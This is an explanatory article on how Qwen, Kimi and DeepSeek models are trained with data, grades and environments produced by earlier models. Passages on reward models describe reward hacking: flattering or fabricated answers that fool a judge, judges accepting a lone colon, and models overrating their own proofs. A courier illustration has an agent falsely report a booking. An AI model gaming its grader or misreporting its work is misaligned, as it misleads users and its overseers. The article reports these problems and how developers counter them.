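CodeQwen1.5 wrote code used to train Qwen2.5-Coder, which then wrote code used to train Qwen3. A bad programming habit that doesn't stop a program from running could have passed from the first model to the third.

### The same facts in other words

Moonshot's pre-training set for Kimi K2 has 15.5 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025) explains that good human-written text is becoming scarce. A model doesn't absorb all the facts in a good encyclopedia article in one pass, but with repeated passes it gains less each time and starts to memorise the wording. Moonshot therefore had a language model rewrite the text, so that K2 would train on the same facts in different words.

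The procedure for factual text had three parts:

1. A set of prompts asked the rewriting model for versions in various styles and from various perspectives, with the facts unchanged.
2. Software cut long documents into pieces, and the model rewrote them in order, with the surrounding text as context. Moonshot's diagram appears to show pieces of 256 tokens in a passage of 4,096, which would make sixteen pieces. Language models tend to shorten long texts when they rewrite them in one go, and this avoids that.
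3. A check compared the meaning of each rewritten passage with its source. Moonshot calls this an "initial" quality control and doesn't give the threshold for rejecting a passage.

Mathematical text went through a similar process. The model rewrote good documents as study notes, and translated material from other languages into English.

Moonshot tested the idea on an early version of K2, using raw text from Wikipedia-style articles and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

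| Training text | Passes through it | SimpleQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76 |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.39 |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.94 |

About 70 per cent of the total gain came from the first rewrite, even though the model trained on that single version ten times. The improvement from more rewriting was therefore less steady than the researchers suggest. If variety were the main benefit, most of the gain should have come when the model saw ten different versions. The rewritten text may have been easier to learn from than the original, for example because it stated facts more directly, but Moonshot doesn't test this.

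Moonshot rewrote each collection of text at most twice for K2's training run, so K2 didn't use the best-scoring arrangement. The researchers list factual accuracy, invented details, unintended toxicity and scale as open problems. They don't name the rewriting model or say what share of the 15.5 trillion tokens was rewritten. The rewriting was self-training if an earlier Kimi model did it, but closer to distillation if the model came from another company.

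### What DeepSeek filters out

DeepSeek is the most cautious of the three about model-written text in pre-training, at least in what it has published. The V4 team filtered web pages to reduce the risk of model collapse. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the target as "batched auto-generated and templated content", which covers more than the output of language models. For example, it would include a site that fills the same template with ten thousand town names, even if no language model was involved. But the filter may let through a single, well-written article by a chatbot.

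V4's training still involved other models despite the filter. Later in pre-training, the team added "agentic" data (records of a model or program using tools to carry out tasks) to improve V4's coding. People rarely write such records, so models probably produced at least some of them, but DeepSeek doesn't say where they came from. After pre-training, V4 also learned directly from other DeepSeek models.

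### Who wrote Qwen3's reasoning examples?

Like R1, Qwen3 began its post-training with a cold start. Its worked examples came from QwQ-32B, the Qwen team's previous reasoning model.

The team started with questions in mathematics, code, logic and science that had either a verified answer or a set of software tests. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an older chat model, to remove questions that were hard to check, such as those with several parts. They also removed any question that this model could answer correctly without writing out its reasoning, because such a question might teach the new model to guess.

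QwQ-32B then wrote several answers to each remaining question. Where all of them were wrong, human annotators checked the answers by hand, perhaps because a question that a strong model always fails may have a faulty answer key. Where at least one was right, the team removed answers that:

- reached the wrong result
- repeated themselves heavily
- were clearly guesses
- had a summary that didn't match the reasoning
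- mixed languages or changed style inappropriately
- looked too similar to questions set aside for testing

The third and fourth filters go beyond the 2022 self-training methods, which checked only the final answer. An answer key can't detect a lucky guess, so a person or a model must have applied these two filters. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* doesn't specify which.

The Qwen team used only a small part of the remaining examples, and it hasn't published how many. It wanted Qwen3 to learn the general form of long reasoning without becoming fixed in QwQ's approach, so that reinforcement learning could still change how the model reasons.

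Reinforcement learning then used only 3,995 problems, compared with 80,000 to 90,000 for R1-Zero. The team chose the hardest problems still within the model's reach. Over 170 training steps, the largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, improved from 70.1 to 85.1 per cent on AIME 2024.

QwQ-32B scored 79.5 per cent on the same competition. Qwen3 was still well below QwQ after imitating its reasoning, and overtook it during training against an answer key. This isn't a clean experiment, because the two models differ in size and the Qwen team deliberately kept the imitation stage short. But the result fits what happened at DeepSeek, where the model-written examples gave the new model a good starting point and the checked problems improved it further.

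In the next stage, the Qwen team trained Qwen3 on its own answers. The team wanted one model that could either reason at length or answer immediately, but worried that training it on quick answers would weaken its reasoning. It therefore had the newly trained model answer the cold-start questions, kept the good answers and mixed them with examples of quick answers. DeepSeek did something similar for R1 with its 800,000 examples, but it restarted from the base model, whereas the Qwen team continued training the same one.

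### Learning from probabilities

In the methods described so far, the existing model writes text, the developer filters it, and the next model learns to reproduce it. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text instead. At each position in that text, the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

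On-policy distillation trains the student on text it wrote itself, so the teacher can help it recover from its own mistakes. If the student makes a mistake in the third line of a solution, that line is part of the training text, and the teacher's probabilities for the fourth line take the mistake into account. A student that imitates a teacher's finished solution is trained only on the teacher's path through the problem, which doesn't show how to recover from the student's mistake.

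Developers measure the gap between student and teacher with a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Call the student's probability for a token p and the teacher's q. At each position in the text, the divergence is

D = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

where the sum runs over every possible next token. Suppose there are only two, "yes" and "no". The student gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

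D = 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.1) = −0.243 + 0.555 ≈ 0.31

Training changes the student's parameters to reduce D. If the student's probabilities move to 0.75 and 0.25, D falls to 0.09, and if they reach 0.9 and 0.1, D is zero.

The word "reverse" refers to the order of the two models. The forward version, Σ q × ln(q ÷ p), weights each token by the teacher's probability and gives 0.23 here. If the teacher instead gives "no" a probability of only 0.01, the forward version doubles to 0.46, but the reverse version nearly quadruples to 1.18. Reverse KL heavily penalizes a student for giving probability to tokens the teacher would almost never write. It also suits on-policy training because it averages over the student's own probabilities, so a developer can estimate it from text the student has written.

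This formula doesn't include the correct answer, so the student would move towards the teacher's 0.9 for "yes" even if the right answer were "no". On-policy distillation therefore passes on the teacher's mistakes along with its skills, and it doesn't reward the student for doing better than the teacher.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

The Qwen team used this method to train most of the smaller Qwen3 models. The team first trained them to imitate text that larger models had written, with and without long reasoning. It then used on-policy distillation, with Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter model as the teacher.

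To see whether the second step was worthwhile, the team took an 8-billion-parameter model that had finished the first step and trained it further in two ways. One copy had reinforcement learning and the other had on-policy distillation, in both cases on mathematics and code only:

| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
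| Before further training | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better on every test with about a tenth of the computing time. One likely reason is that the teacher provides much more information, with a full set of target probabilities for every token. In reinforcement learning, an answer thousands of tokens long gets only a single score, so it takes many attempts to determine which parts mattered.

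The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which had itself gone through reinforcement learning. A developer without a strong teacher can't use the method that takes less compute. The finished Qwen3-8B scored 76.0 per cent on AIME 2024, below both possible teachers, which scored 81.4 and 85.7. The small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's examples also scored below R1.

The Qwen team also claims that distillation widens the range of problems the student can solve at all. It bases this on the share of AIME questions the model got right at least once in 64 attempts. After reinforcement learning, that share stayed at 90.0 per cent for 2024 and 83.3 per cent for 2025. After distillation, it rose to 93.3 and 86.7 per cent. But each competition has only 30 questions, so each gain is a single question. The claim may be true, but this is little evidence for it.

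### DeepSeek V4's specialists

DeepSeek used on-policy distillation for a different purpose in V4. It wanted to combine several models of the same generation into one.

DeepSeek post-trained V4 in mostly the same way as its previous model, V3.2. V3.2's post-training included a stage of mixed reinforcement learning, in which one model practises many kinds of tasks in the same run. For V4, DeepSeek dropped that stage entirely and instead merged the subject specialists described earlier.

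The specialists also differed in how long they reasoned. V4 has one setting that answers without a chain of thought, one that reasons at moderate length, and one that reasons as thoroughly as it can. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek gave each setting its own limit on text length and its own penalty for long answers.

DeepSeek uses this arrangement because, by its account, the usual ways of combining skills, such as mixed reinforcement learning and averaging the parameters of separately trained models, make a model worse at some of them. Results from Qwen3 partly support this. After its reasoning training, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 83.8 per cent on AIME 2024 and 68.4 on LiveCodeBench. After two more stages of training on general tasks, it was much better at following instructions, but its scores had dropped to 81.4 and 65.7. The Qwen team suspects that the broader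 training weakened the model's specialised skills, and accepted the loss.

DeepSeek says distillation avoids most of this damage but gives no measurements alongside the claim, such as a comparison between V4 and its mathematics specialist.

The loss for V4 adds up the reverse KL divergences from all the teachers, each with a weight:

L = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + w_N D_N

DeepSeek explains that the student should learn from whichever specialist suits the task, although its description, taken literally, would have every teacher influence every piece of text, even the coding specialist on a poem. DeepSeek also sorts the training examples by teacher, so that only one teacher's final layer has to be in a chip's memory at a time. So in practice, each example probably has one teacher.

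Earlier work had often used a shortcut that considers only the token the student actually wrote and uses ln(q ÷ p) for that token in place of the advantage in reinforcement learning. In the example with two tokens, the student writes "yes" 60 per cent of the time, which gives ln(0.9 ÷ 0.6) = +0.41, and "no" 40 per cent of the time, which gives ln(0.1 ÷ 0.4) = −1.39. The weighted average is −0.31, which is the right value with the sign reversed, but each individual value is far from that average. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable, so it used the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

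Storing that many numbers for every position and every teacher would take too much space, so DeepSeek saves the output of the teacher's last internal layer, which for V4-Pro is 7,168 numbers, and recomputes the probabilities from it when needed. This makes the stored data about eighteen times smaller.

The student trains on its own text here, so anything that distorts that text also distorts what it learns. Hardware failures interrupt long training runs, and DeepSeek also interrupts jobs to make room for more urgent ones. Short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption, so restarting unfinished answers from the beginning would over-represent short ones and gradually teach the model to write less. DeepSeek therefore saves every token as the model produces it and resumes each answer where it stopped.

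### Kimi K3's nine teachers

Moonshot seems to have arrived at nearly the same design for K3. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on Substack, it trained nine teachers of its own, one for each of three levels of reasoning effort in general tasks, agentic tasks and coding. *Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory*, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives the same number of teachers and the same order of stages: supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning for the nine specialists, then on-policy distillation from all of them.

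Both are secondary accounts of Moonshot's report, but they agree with each other and with how the product works. Moonshot launched K3 with maximum effort as the default and promised low- and high-effort modes in later updates. Those three modes presumably correspond to the teachers' three levels.

A coding specialist at low effort and one at maximum effort need different rewards, because the first should stop early and the second should keep checking its work. A single model practising both would receive conflicting signals unless it could reliably tell the two situations apart. With nine specialists, the developer can set up each training run separately, then train the final model to behave like the right specialist for the requested mode.

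### Teaching the next generation or merging the current one

Developers use the word "teacher" for two kinds of model. QwQ-32B, CodeQwen1.5 and the Qwen2.5 models were already finished when the Qwen team used them to produce data for a later generation. The specialists for V4 and K3 were not earlier products. DeepSeek trained its specialists from the V4 base model, so they couldn't have existed until V4's pre-training was complete, and they share their starting parameters with the student.

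Merging is therefore weak evidence about whether an older model can help to build a better one. V4's mathematics specialist acquires its additional skill over the base model through its own fine-tuning data and reinforcement learning, and distillation then transfers that skill to the final model.

The smaller Qwen3 models are an intermediate case because they learn from much larger teachers of the same generation. This makes them cheaper to train, but they score lower than their teachers on AIME.

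A developer may use both kinds in one project. The Qwen team pre-trained Qwen3 on text from Qwen2.5 models, gave it a cold start on reasoning from QwQ-32B, and then used its largest versions to teach the smaller ones. An error in Qwen2.5's textbooks could reach the 8-billion-parameter model both through its own pre-training text and through the probabilities of a teacher trained on the same text. On-policy distillation would not correct the error, because the teacher would also give the wrong answer a high probability.

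## Who grades the answers when there is no answer key?

The specialist models that taught V4 learned partly through reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt. In mathematics and programming, an answer key or a set of tests can supply that score, and persuasive wording doesn't affect it.

Many tasks have no such check. Two good letters of condolence may not share a single sentence, so comparing them with a model letter is a poor way to grade them. Advice, summaries and stories have the same problem, and so do mathematical proofs. A question that asks for a proof already states the conclusion, so only the reasoning is left to grade. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained only on final answers still often write invalid proofs and accept invalid ones as correct.

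The older solution is a scalar reward model, a network that predicts how people would rank answers by giving each one a single score. DeepSeek used two in the last stage of R1's training. Such models need many human rankings, don't explain their scores, and are open to reward hacking.

The newer solution is a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment of an answer and ends with a score or a choice. The three developers differ in which model they use, what they train it on, and how much of the grading they leave to people.

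### Qwen3: rules, references and human preferences

The Qwen team kept the most human input. After its reasoning training, Qwen3 had a further round of reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, for which the *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes three types of reward:

- **Rules.** When an instruction has a checkable result, such as a required format, software gives the score.
- **A model with a reference answer.** Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compares the response with a reference answer and scores it, much as V3 did when DeepSeek selected R1's training examples.
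- **A model without a reference answer.** For the remaining questions, a reward model trained on human preferences gives a single number.

An older model or a separate network, rather than Qwen3 itself, does the judging in this arrangement, and the scores depend on a rule, a reference answer or people's preferences. Qwen3's instruction following improved during its general training, but that training combined several stages and all three rewards, so the improvement doesn't show how much the model judges contributed.

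### How Kimi K2 ranks its own answers

Moonshot went further with Kimi K2, which judges its own work. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 writes several answers to the same request, then acts as a critic, comparing them in pairs and ranking them.

Moonshot first had to make K2 a competent judge. During supervised fine-tuning, it trained the model on a mixture of public and in-house preference data, which records which of two answers is better. It also wrote rubrics, or lists of criteria, for the critic to apply. According to *Kimi K2*, these come in three groups:

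- Core rubrics ask for clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery.
- Prescriptive rubrics are bans intended to prevent reward hacking. An answer must not open with a compliment, and it must not explain why it is a good answer.
- Moonshot's data team writes other rubrics for particular kinds of instruction.

Moonshot can make some criteria mandatory. Otherwise K2 may weigh them against its own sense of what makes a good answer.

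A small invented example shows how this produces a reward. Suppose a user has one free evening a week and asks whether to learn the guitar or the piano. The rubric has three lines:

1. Make one clear choice.
2. Don't compliment the user or the question.
3. Give reasons that fit the user's situation.

Answer A calls this a wonderful question and says that both instruments are rewarding, so the choice depends on taste. Answer B recommends the piano, because a beginner can play a clean note on the first evening and won't lose much practice time to sore fingers. The critic might write that A breaks the first two rules and ignores the user's limited time, while B meets all three criteria. It therefore prefers B.

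Moonshot doesn't explain how it converts rankings into numbers. The simplest way is to give the winner 1 and the loser 0. The average is then 0.5, so B is 0.5 above it and A is 0.5 below. For each answer, K2's training tries to reduce

(r − r̄ − τ × ln(π ÷ π_old))²

where r is the answer's reward and r̄ is the average. π is the probability that the updated model gives to the answer, and π_old is the probability before the update. The constant τ keeps the changes small. The expression reaches zero when π ÷ π_old equals e raised to the power (r − r̄) ÷ τ. If τ is 1, training pushes B towards being 1.65 times as probable as before, and A towards 0.61 times. If τ is 5, the targets are 1.11 and 0.90. Over many questions, K2 would learn to give fewer compliments and more direct answers.

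Suppose Answer C also recommends the piano and adds that studies have found adults learn it twice as fast as the guitar. If K2 made up those studies, C is worse than B. But C also satisfies all three lines of the rubric, and its reason sounds stronger. A critic that doesn't check the claim could rank C first, and training would then teach K2 to make up studies.

Moonshot acknowledges a milder form of this problem. It bans phrases like "I might be wrong", and its core rubrics favour single, decisive answers. It says the system may therefore reward confident answers to questions that call for caution, and that K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty.

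### What keeps the critic honest

K2 also trains on tasks with checkable results during the same reinforcement learning run, and Moonshot uses its attempts at these tasks to keep updating the critic. If the critic scores an elegant wrong solution above a clumsy right one, the answer key can reveal the mistake, and training can presumably correct it.

Moonshot argues that a critic that gets better at judging mathematics will also get better at judging advice or fiction. This is plausible for some faults. The critic may learn from mathematics that a fluent answer isn't always correct, which would help it judge Answer C. But it can't learn from an answer key whether a letter is kind or a story is dull. Moonshot reports no measurement of how much of the critic's skill transfers.

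Some of the "verifiable" tasks also depend on models. When an instruction sets a word limit, software can count the words, but a model judges whether K2 followed subtler instructions. Another check looks for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. Moonshot also trained a judge model to find factual claims unsupported by the text K2 was given, and uses its verdicts as a reward. Moonshot doesn't say which tasks it uses to train the critic. If these are among them, the critic learns partly from other models' judgments.

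Moonshot hasn't published a comparison of K2 trained with and without self-critique. The finished model did well on open-ended tests. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, which compares answers to difficult requests, K2 had a win rate of 85.0 per cent, compared with 68.5 for Claude Opus 4 and 59.3 for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. But the judge in Arena-Hard is also a language model, and it may favour the same features that K2's critic rewards.

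Human votes are better evidence. On LMSYS Arena, a website where visitors compare answers without knowing which models wrote them, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on 17 July 2025, after more than 3,000 votes. The ranking makes it unlikely that self-critique had badly distorted K2's answers, but it doesn't show that self-critique improved them, because the votes reflect everything that went into K2.

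### Judges that write their own criteria

DeepSeek was already using a model to judge its own answers in 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a test on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. V3 averaged 87.0 per cent, about the same as the best version of GPT-4o, at 86.7. When V3 judged each pair six times and took a majority vote, its average rose to 89.6.

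Voting across six judgements removed about a fifth of V3's errors. The largest gain came on reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 84.3 to 89.2 per cent, while the score for ordinary chat stayed at 96.9. Voting can correct mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, such as a slip in checking a calculation, but not a bias that appears in all six judgements.

DeepSeek then used V3, with voting, to give feedback on V3's own answers to open-ended questions. It called this "self-feedback" and used the same term for V4.1-Flash's October 2026 update. That update may therefore have used the same kind of self-grading, though DeepSeek hasn't confirmed this.

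Kimi K2's critic applies criteria that mostly exist before it receives the question. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), DeepSeek researchers trained a judge to write its own criteria, using a method they called Self-Principled Critique Tuning. They built the 27-billion-parameter judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, on Google's open-weight Gemma-2-27B rather than on one of DeepSeek's own models.

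For each question, the judge writes a set of principles, assesses the answers against them, and gives scores. The researchers run the judge several times on the same question. In the example above, it might emphasise the user's limited time in one run, the cost of a piano in another, and how soon the user could play with friends in a third. The system then combines the scores by voting. The researchers also trained a "meta" reward model to improve on simple voting.

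DeepSeek's paper "Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling" found that running a 27-billion-parameter judge more times improved scoring more than using larger judges, up to 671 billion parameters. A small judge is cheaper to run, and a developer may need millions of judgements in a training run. The comparison measured how well the judge scores answers, not whether a chatbot trained on those scores becomes more useful.

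A judge that writes its own principles can handle questions that no rubric writer anticipated, but if it chooses bad principles, its grades can be wrong even when it applies them carefully.

### Proofs, and a check on the checker

Shao and colleagues, who released DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025, have published the most detailed account of this kind of training. The model writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language and grades them. Its grades are easier to test than opinions about an essay because mathematicians can agree on whether a proof is valid.

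The researchers collected 17,503 problems from contest collections on Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. A version of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds. Experts then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw.

The researchers used these scores to train a verifier. It started as a version of V3.2-Exp already fine-tuned on mathematics and code. For each proof, it lists any problems and gives a score, and its own reward is

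R = 1 − |its score − the expert's score|

provided that it follows the required format. If the expert gave a proof 0.5, a verifier that also gives 0.5 earns 1, and a verifier that gives 1 earns 0.5.

The verifier can earn this reward in full by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invents the error it reports. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's written analyses, and trained a "meta-verifier" on those grades to check whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. In the next round of training, the researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score based on an invented error could earn nothing.

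On proofs held out for testing, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's own scores for the proofs stayed just as accurate. The improvement is probably real, but the verifier had been trained to get high scores from the meta-verifier, so new expert grades would have been stronger evidence.

The next step was to train a proof writer, using the verifier as the judge. The proof writer started from the verifier's parameters, but when asked to write a proof and assess it in a single response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

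The researchers responded by rewarding honest self-assessment. The proof counts for 76 per cent of the reward and the self-assessment for 24 per cent. The second part depends on how close the model's score for its own proof is to the verifier's, multiplied by a grade for the quality of its analysis. If the analysis gets full marks, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
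|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

For any given proof, the model always earns a higher reward by scoring it accurately. But an honest account of a fatally flawed proof earns less than an overconfident account of a nearly correct one, so the model can't get a high reward just by admitting failure. A false claim would probably earn less than the table shows, because an analysis that misses a real flaw should get a lower grade.

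### Replacing the experts

As the proof writer improved, its mistakes became subtler and took experts longer to find. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. When an analysis reports a problem, the meta-verifier checks it several times, and the analysis counts only if most of those checks confirm the problem.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score as its label.
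4. If no analysis finds a real problem, the label is 1.
5. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

Repeated analysis helps when the verifier can catch a flaw only occasionally. If each analysis has a 5 per cent chance of catching it, and the analyses are independent, 64 of them will catch it at least once about 96 per cent of the time. If the verifier doesn't understand the relevant theorem, its chance may be close to zero, and more attempts won't help. The system would then label a bad proof as perfect and use that example to train the next verifier.

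Automatic labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds of training. The researchers say quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they don't give a percentage.

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved four from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and got partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human. Mathematical experts, not the model, graded these proofs.

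The model needed a lot of computation to achieve this. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, a total of 4,096 analyses. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of its analyses, and wrote one revision per pair, or 512 in all. It could repeat this for up to 16 rounds, stopping when a proof passed all 64 analyses.

These results show that the verifier could guide a search towards valid proofs, at least on contest problems. Shao and colleagues don't report contest results without the meta-verifier or the automatic labels, so it's unclear how much either added. Experts also graded the model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, where it beat DeepMind's DeepThink on the basic half and came close to it on the advanced half. The remaining tests are weaker evidence because they used the model's own verifier as the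 judge. In one of them, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems.

### V4 and K3

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that with V4 the team stopped using scalar reward models for tasks without simple checks. Instead, the model in training grades its own attempts against rubrics and learns to judge while it learns to answer.

DeepSeek gives two reasons for combining the roles. A model that can reason through a difficult request can use the same reasoning to assess an answer to it, and a capable judge needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations. DeepSeek says this produced "highly robust scoring" and better performance, but gives no figures for either. It also doesn't say how many annotations it used or what reward the model gets for judging well. DeepSeekMath-V2 was rewarded for agreeing with expert scores, and V4's human annotations may have been used in the same way.

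Less is clear about K3. Tim Rots, who independently implemented its design from Moonshot AI's paper, lists an "agentic generative reward model" among K3's post-training methods. The name could mean a judge that uses tools to inspect an answer, or one that grades work done by agents. Rots's code includes reward models only as separate functions, with no program to run reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether K3's judge helped.

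The published systems differ in who judges and what people supply:

| System | Judge | What people supplied | Evidence that the judge helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a separate reward model | Preference data | Better instruction following, but several changes at once |
| Kimi K2 | K2 itself | Rubrics and preference data | Strong results overall, no separate test |
| DeepSeek-GRM | A model built on Gemma-2-27B | Not specified here | More accurate judging with repeated runs |
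| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Its own verifier, checked by a meta-verifier | Expert scores for proofs and analyses | Expert-graded contest results, no separate test |
| DeepSeek-V4 | V4 itself | Rubrics and a few annotations | No published figures |

### The case against self-grading

A model that grades its own answers can miss mistakes that come from false information it has learned. If K2 has learned a false medical claim, for example, it may include the claim in an answer and then accept it when grading that answer. Reinforcement learning then makes K2 more likely to repeat the claim. A separate judge can also be wrong, but it is less likely to make the same errors as the writer.

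Reward hacking doesn't require any shared belief, because describing the same answer more flatteringly may raise its score as much as improving it. K2's ban on answers that explain their own merits is a response to this. Training the model and judge together adds another risk, because the judge's standards change while the model is learning to meet them. Scores could then rise steadily while people see no improvement.

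The developers address different parts of the problem. Moonshot uses checkable tasks to correct the critic, which should help with reasoning errors but less with matters of taste. Shao and colleagues check the judge's explanations as well as its scores, which makes it harder for unfounded explanations to pass. But the meta-verifier is also a language model, and it ultimately depends on expert grades. For V4, DeepSeek argues that better reasoning makes a better judge. That helps against careless mistakes, but a capable model may also be better at finding arguments that its judge accepts.

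Independent research supports the concern, though none of the studies below tested these systems. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that language models tend to rate their own text above text by other models or people, and that this bias is stronger in models that are better at recognising their own writing. The bias matters a great deal when a model judges a competition between different companies' models. It matters less for K2's self-critique, because K2 wrote all the answers it compares and may favour them equally. The bias could still slow K2's progress towards a style unlike its own.

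*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) tested models that decide whether a response matches a reference answer, the job that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did for Qwen3. Judges from several model families, including leading commercial ones, accepted responses that contained only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". A model in training could find such a trick by accident and would then get the full reward for writing almost nothing.

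Zhao and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by training a judge on examples of these empty responses. A developer can do the same for any trick it has noticed. Examples of tricks that look like good answers, such as Answer C's invented studies, are harder to collect because someone has to check the facts first.

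## How do models build the environments that agents train in?

Agents practise in environments, which are simulated or isolated workspaces with tools, a task and a way to check the result. Developers now have existing models do much of the building. When an agent moves a delivery date or repairs a program, it leaves behind a changed database or a program that runs, so software can often check the result directly. An essay's grader has only the text to judge.

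### The parts of an environment

Suppose a courier company wants an agent to answer its customers' messages. A practice environment for that agent needs:

- **Tools.** These are functions that the agent can call, such as one that looks up a parcel and another that changes its delivery date.
- **A starting state.** Parcel 4417 is due on Thursday, and the courier has two free slots on Saturday.
- **A task.** The customer will be away on Thursday and wants the parcel on another day.
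- **A simulated user.** A language model plays the customer and replies to the agent's questions. Environments for repairing software often leave this part out, because a written description of the fault is enough.
- **A check.** Software or a judge decides how well the agent did, for example by looking up the parcel's new date.

Researchers who generate environments automatically use similar definitions. In *Skill2Env* (2026), an environment is E = (X, κ, W₀), where X is the tools and the software that runs them, κ is a package of instructions for a type of work, and W₀ is the set of files the agent starts with. A task is T = (g, E, V), where g is the instruction and V is the evaluator. When the agent stops, the evaluator scores the final state s_L to give a reward r = V(s_L) from 0 to 1. This reward depends only on the final state, so an agent that guessed the customer's postcode could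 score as well as one that asked for it.

*Envs-FORGE* (2026), which covers agents that work at a command line, adds a reference solution to the list and notes that the parts depend on one another. If a model rewrites the courier task to ask for Sunday but leaves Saturday in the check, an agent that does the job correctly will fail. A generator therefore has to rewrite the instruction, solution and tests together. *Envs-FORGE* also chooses whether to make each task harder, easier or simply different for the agent in training, much as the Qwen team chose maths problems that Qwen3 could solve some of the time.

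Developers can fine-tune a model on recordings of an existing model's successes in an environment, or train it there directly by reinforcement learning. In *Kimi Researcher*, an account of its research agent, Moonshot AI argues for reinforcement learning because recordings depend on particular versions of the tools, so a model trained on them adapts badly when the tools change. Moonshot used both methods for Kimi K2.

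### Kimi K2's invented tools

Real workplaces are poor places to train an agent in large numbers. They cost money, hold private data and rarely let strangers in. Moonshot's answer in *Kimi K2* was to simulate them, in a pipeline that runs as follows:

1. **Collect real tools.** The team took more than 3,000 tools from GitHub. These follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to other software.
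2. **Invent more.** Starting from broad categories such as financial trading, software applications and robot control, the pipeline produced narrower fields of work within each category and then specialised tools for each field. Each tool has an interface, a description and an account of what it does. This step produced more than 20,000 tools.
3. **Create agents.** The pipeline wrote many different system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play, and gave each agent its own combination of tools. The result was thousands of agents.
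4. **Write tasks.** Each agent got tasks ranging from simple to complex. Every task came with a rubric that sets out what counts as success, which patterns of tool use to expect, and points along the way to check.
5. **Play the tasks out.** Language models played users with different personalities and ways of writing. A simulator stood in for the tools, kept track of what each call had changed, and sometimes made calls fail or succeed only in part.
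6. **Filter.** A language model judged each recording against the rubric, and Moonshot kept only the recordings that passed.

About 87 per cent of the tools in this collection are invented. Moonshot collected specifications for the real ones, but in the pipeline as described, the simulator answers the agents' calls. Even the real tools may therefore have simulated behaviour.

Moonshot says the pipeline can produce tens of thousands of training examples, which it used for supervised fine-tuning. For other kinds of fine-tuning data, the company had its previous model, K1.5, and several in-house specialists write candidate answers. Moonshot does not name the models that invented the tools, played the users or acted as agents.

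### One task from start to finish

Moonshot describes the pipeline in general terms, so the courier is an invented illustration of how a single example might pass through it.

The pipeline starts with the category of transport and logistics and narrows it to the field of parcel delivery. A model then writes four tools: `find_parcel`, `list_slots`, `change_date` and `charge_fee`. Another prompt creates the agent, a polite assistant that must confirm a customer's postcode before changing anything.

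The next task is to move parcel 4417 to a day when the customer is home. The rubric requires the agent to confirm the postcode, look up the free slots before offering one, and finish with a delivery date the customer has accepted. The agent must also ask before charging a fee.

A model plays the customer, a man in a hurry who writes in fragments and gets his postcode wrong the first time. The agent asks again, gets the right one and calls `list_slots`. The simulator returns two slots on Saturday. The customer picks the morning, but when the agent calls `change_date`, the simulator returns one of the deliberate failures, a message that someone has just taken that slot.

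Suppose the pipeline runs the task twice. In the first recording, the agent tells the customer what happened, offers the afternoon slot, and books it when he agrees. In the second, the agent ignores the error and tells him that his parcel will come on Saturday morning. The judge checks both recordings against the rubric. The first passes and becomes a training example, including the failed call and the recovery. The judge should reject the second because no booking exists.

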